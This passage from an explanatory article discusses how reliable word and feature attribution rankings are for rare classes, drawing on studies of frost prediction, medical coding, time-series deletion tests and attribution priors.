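| 1:5 | 20 of 20 |
| 1:20 | 20 of 20 |

The paper's explanation is that a smaller minority class constrains training less, so more models fit almost equally well while relying on different features. It concludes that instability is "essentially universal" in healthcare and fraud detection, where imbalance is common. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because its features were strongly correlated by design. In the paper's test on 20 Newsgroups, most words were nearly independent, and the least stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", had a correlation of only 0.37. If the total number of examples stayed fixed in the simulation, more imbalance also meant fewer minority examples, so the small number of minority examples could explain some of the effect. The rankings also covered the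 whole dataset, not the minority class alone.

A weather study separates relative from absolute rarity more clearly. Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict frost events in Poland from eight atmospheric variables (*Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*). Frost made up only 1% of the data, but the training set still contained about 2,500 frost events. On the test set, the F1 score was 0.51 for frost and 1.00 for no frost.

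The researchers changed each input slightly, discarded changes that altered the predicted class, and measured how closely the new ranking of the eight variables matched the original. Random noise changed the integrated gradients rankings more for frost events than for ordinary days. To keep the values realistic, the researchers then moved each input slightly toward another real observation instead of adding noise. For frost events, the average rank correlation with the original was then 0.98 for DeepLIFT, 0.89 for integrated gradients and 0.77 for LRP. LRP sometimes returned zero for every variable, which helps explain its lower correlation.

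These figures measure stability when the input changes, while Caraker and colleagues measured stability after retraining the model. The figures also don't show that the rankings were right. An F1 of 0.51 means the network missed many events or raised many false alarms, and a network can be consistently wrong about frost. Eight variables also offer far fewer opportunities for chance matches than thousands of words.

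For text, the clearest figures by class size measure accuracy. Medical coding assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes, and many of the codes are rare. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Edin and others that the F1 for a code rises with the logarithm of its frequency up to roughly 100 training examples and then levels off. That number isn't a threshold for trustworthy rankings, because a classifier can predict accurately from spurious words. The Spoken class had about 300 training texts per run, far more than 100, and still produced no list.

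Of these studies, only the one on web texts compared word attributions between text classes of different sizes, and its eight classes also differ in vocabulary and length. A direct test would cut one class's training set from 500 documents to 100, 20 and 5, and repeat the attributions many times at each size. Such tests are scarce for text. The claim that rankings mislead more for rare classes is therefore based on the chance calculation, related evidence from images and numerical data, and a few comparisons between text classes.

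### Why average test scores hide rare classes

A classifier that never predicts a class containing 1% of the documents can still be right 99% of the time. In the same way, an overall success rate can hide poor word rankings for a rare class. Suppose the top-ranked word passes a deletion test in 90% of 990 documents from common classes, but in only 2 of 10 documents from a rare class. The overall success rate is 89.3%, almost the same as for the common classes alone.

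Reporting the rare class separately reveals the problem, but ten documents are too few to measure it well. With 2 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%, so the test can't distinguish a ranking that almost never works from one that works half the time.

In medical coding, the gap between micro F1 and macro F1 shows how unevenly a classifier performs across codes. Micro F1 pools all decisions, so common codes dominate it, while macro F1 weights every code equally. A standard encoder that Motzfeldt and colleagues tested had a micro F1 of 0.48 and a macro F1 of 0.25. Studies of word rankings could also report both kinds of average.

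Even with equal weights, deletion tests can work differently for different classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found this in classifiers for sequences of measurements, in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They replaced the measurements with neutral values such as zero, starting once with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked, and compared the predicted probabilities. The replacement methods that worked best on average often showed the largest differences between classes. They suspect that the classifiers had learned to associate the neutral values with one of the classes.

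Text classifiers could easily have the same problem. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text a 95% probability of belonging to the most common class. Deleting words from a document in that class may hardly change the prediction, so even a good ranking looks poor. In a document from a rare class, deleting words in any order eventually moves the prediction toward the common class, so a poor ranking appears accurate. Running the classifier on an empty text shows whether to expect this bias, and comparing each ranking with random deletions in the same document reduces it.

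To keep an average from hiding such differences, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty:

adjusted score = average score − α · Δ

With two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between their average scores. With more classes, it is half the mean of these differences over all pairs of classes. If a ranking method scores 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and the classes are equally common, the average is 0.5. With α = 1, the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. A large penalty shows that scores differ between classes, but not whether the rankings or the test caused the difference.

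The same team investigated that question in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). They generated two equally large classes of sequences with the distinguishing pattern at known positions, and made the pattern stronger or longer in one class. Attribution methods located the pattern better in that class in seven of the eight datasets, but the deletion-style test gave better scores to attributions for the other class in six of the eight. Correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

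The classes were the same size, so imbalance can't be the cause. A classifier may also rely on only part of a long pattern, so an explanation that doesn't highlight all of it isn't necessarily wrong. For rare text classes, the result is still a reason not to treat a higher deletion score for one class as proof that its keywords are better.

### Training again and counting documents

Repeated training is the most direct remedy for unstable rankings. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), agreement among four models predicted whether a fifth would agree with them. The fifth matched in 89.2% of cases when agreement was high, but in only 34.1%, barely more than chance, when it was low. These figures aren't specific to rare classes, but the procedure can work for a single document, so it is useful when a class has only a few documents.

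Caraker and colleagues also estimate how many models it takes to put two features in a reliable order:

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores across models, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. If σ is 1, 11 models are enough when Δ is 0.5, but 271 are needed when Δ is 0.1. For interchangeable words, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem. In a rare class, σ is likely to be large, so it may be better to report groups of tied words than a ranking from 1 to 20.

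Retraining with new seeds doesn't remove chance matches, because each classifier learns from the same five documents. Leaving out one document at a time is more informative. A word that drops off the list when one document is left out depended on that document. With five documents, this takes five extra training runs, but a word that occurs in three of the documents by chance can stay on the list in every run.

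Printing document counts beside the scores is a much easier precaution. Wessel and Horych (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, used LIME to explain a RoBERTa classifier that detects biased language in the news. They took the five highest-scoring words in each biased sentence and averaged each word's scores. The top words in the resulting list of 4,237, such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", occurred only once in the dataset.

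Wessel and Horych suggest that the classifier focuses too much on rare, emotional words. That may be true, but averaging could put such words at the top even if the classifier treated all words alike. Suppose every word has a true average score of 0.2, and individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. Among 500 words that occur once, the highest average will be about 0.8. Among 500 words that occur 25 times, it will be only about 0.32, because averaging 25 scores cancels most of the variation. A class with few training examples has many words that occur only once, so they are especially likely to fill the top of its list.

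The following invented list is for a class about law with five training posts in a collection with 1,000 other posts:

| Word | Mean score | Law posts | Other posts | Chance matches expected among 2,000 equally common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoline | 3.0 | 1 of 5 | 0 | no basis for an estimate |
| Tuesday | 2.4 | 3 of 5 | 100 | 17 |
| plaintiff | 2.1 | 4 of 5 | 2 | fewer than one in a million |

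The name has the highest score and "plaintiff" the lowest, but the counts support "plaintiff" far more than the other two words. The scores may still be faithful, in which case the classifier relies on a name and a day of the week. The counts show which words the training data link to the class by more than chance, but they don't show which words the classifier uses.

A simple linear classifier serves the same purpose for longer lists. Rönnqvist and colleagues compared SACX with a linear support vector machine and with a ranking by word counts adjusted for how common each word is. Both alternatives produced lists for Spoken. The support vector machine's list included "applause", "interview", "we" and "you", so the texts do contain recognisable words even though the encoder gave no stable list.

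For the other classes, the linear model's 100 best words reappeared in 92% of the runs on average, compared with 74% for SACX. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the linear model could choose 1,000 words per class in each run, while SACX could choose only 20 per text. Still, a word that is high on the encoder's list but low on both simple lists is worth checking. It may be noise, or the encoder may be using what it learned about the word in pre-training, as the newsgroup network did with "weightlessness".

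### Telling the classifier which words matter

Better reporting can expose a spurious word but can't stop the classifier from learning it. An attribution prior addresses this during training by penalising the classifier if its word scores differ from chosen targets. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used the loss

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ (a_i − t_i)²

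where a_i is a word's integrated gradients score, t_i is its target, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only words on a list supplied by the developer have targets. A target of zero discourages the classifier from using a word, and a target of one encourages it.

Liu and Avci first applied this to a convolutional network that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. The ordinary network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic. Training with attribution targets of zero for words that describe identities lowered the probability to 0.141. F1 on the original test set rose from 0.728 to 0.752, and on artificial sentences the differences in false positives between identities nearly disappeared. The change in predictions matters because training against an attribution method could lower a word's score while the model still relied on the word.

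In a second experiment, the researchers used less training data and gave known toxic words a target of one. With 1% of the data, or about 960 comments, the average score of "moron" rose from −0.002 to 0.044. With 5%, it rose from 0.002 to 0.462. Test accuracy improved considerably at both sizes, but the benefit faded as the ordinary network got enough data to learn the words itself. At the smallest sizes, a rule that flagged any comment with a listed word did better than either network. Such a rule may therefore be the better choice when a class has very few examples and a good word list already exists.

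Someone has to supply the words for these priors, and a zero target for an identity word also makes the network ignore that word when a commenter uses it as an insult. A keyword list from a network trained this way is also no longer independent evidence about the class, because a word like "moron" may be at the top only because of the penalty.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* gets the targets from models instead of people. Its method, CAP, gives a large language model the text and the names of all the classes, hides words at random, and records how the probability of the correct class changes. A linear fit to these changes gives each word a score. Listing the classes is meant to direct the model's attention to words that distinguish similar classes. In a request to check an alarm, for example, "check" should matter more than "alarm", which also occurs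 in requests to set one. The full version combines these scores with LIME scores from the same language model and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa classifier, then trains a new classifier to match the combined scores.

The table shows the accuracy with five training examples per class. The altered requests contain words that point to a wrong class.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Integrated gradients as prior | Full combination | Ordinary training, altered requests | Full combination, altered requests |
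|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWU64 | 75.6% | 77.0% | 79.1% | 62.4% | 70.6% |
| Banking77 | 74.0% | 79.1% | 78.6% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| Clinc150 | 88.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 74.7% |

On two of the three datasets, integrated gradients alone did about as well as the full combination on ordinary requests. This is surprising, because its scores come from a classifier trained on the same few examples, and the researchers warn that the scores inherit the classifier's biases. The results on altered requests may also favour CAP, because the researchers used CAP's keyword lists to choose which classes to confuse. Every class had five examples, so the experiment did not test one small class among many large ones.

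People can also correct individual predictions. Hackstein and Bender generate altered images that change the classifier's prediction, ask an expert for the correct label, and add the images to the training set. If the expert says the label hasn't changed, the classifier must have responded to a false cue. In one test, the task was to detect smiles in photographs, with 30 majority examples for each minority one. The method raised F1 from 81.3% to 88.4% with 100 minority examples, but only from 87.3% to 88.7% with 200. Their "expert" was another classifier trained on plenty of balanced data, which someone with a rare class wouldn't have. With text, a person could be the expert, replacing "henry" with another name and confirming that the post is still about space.
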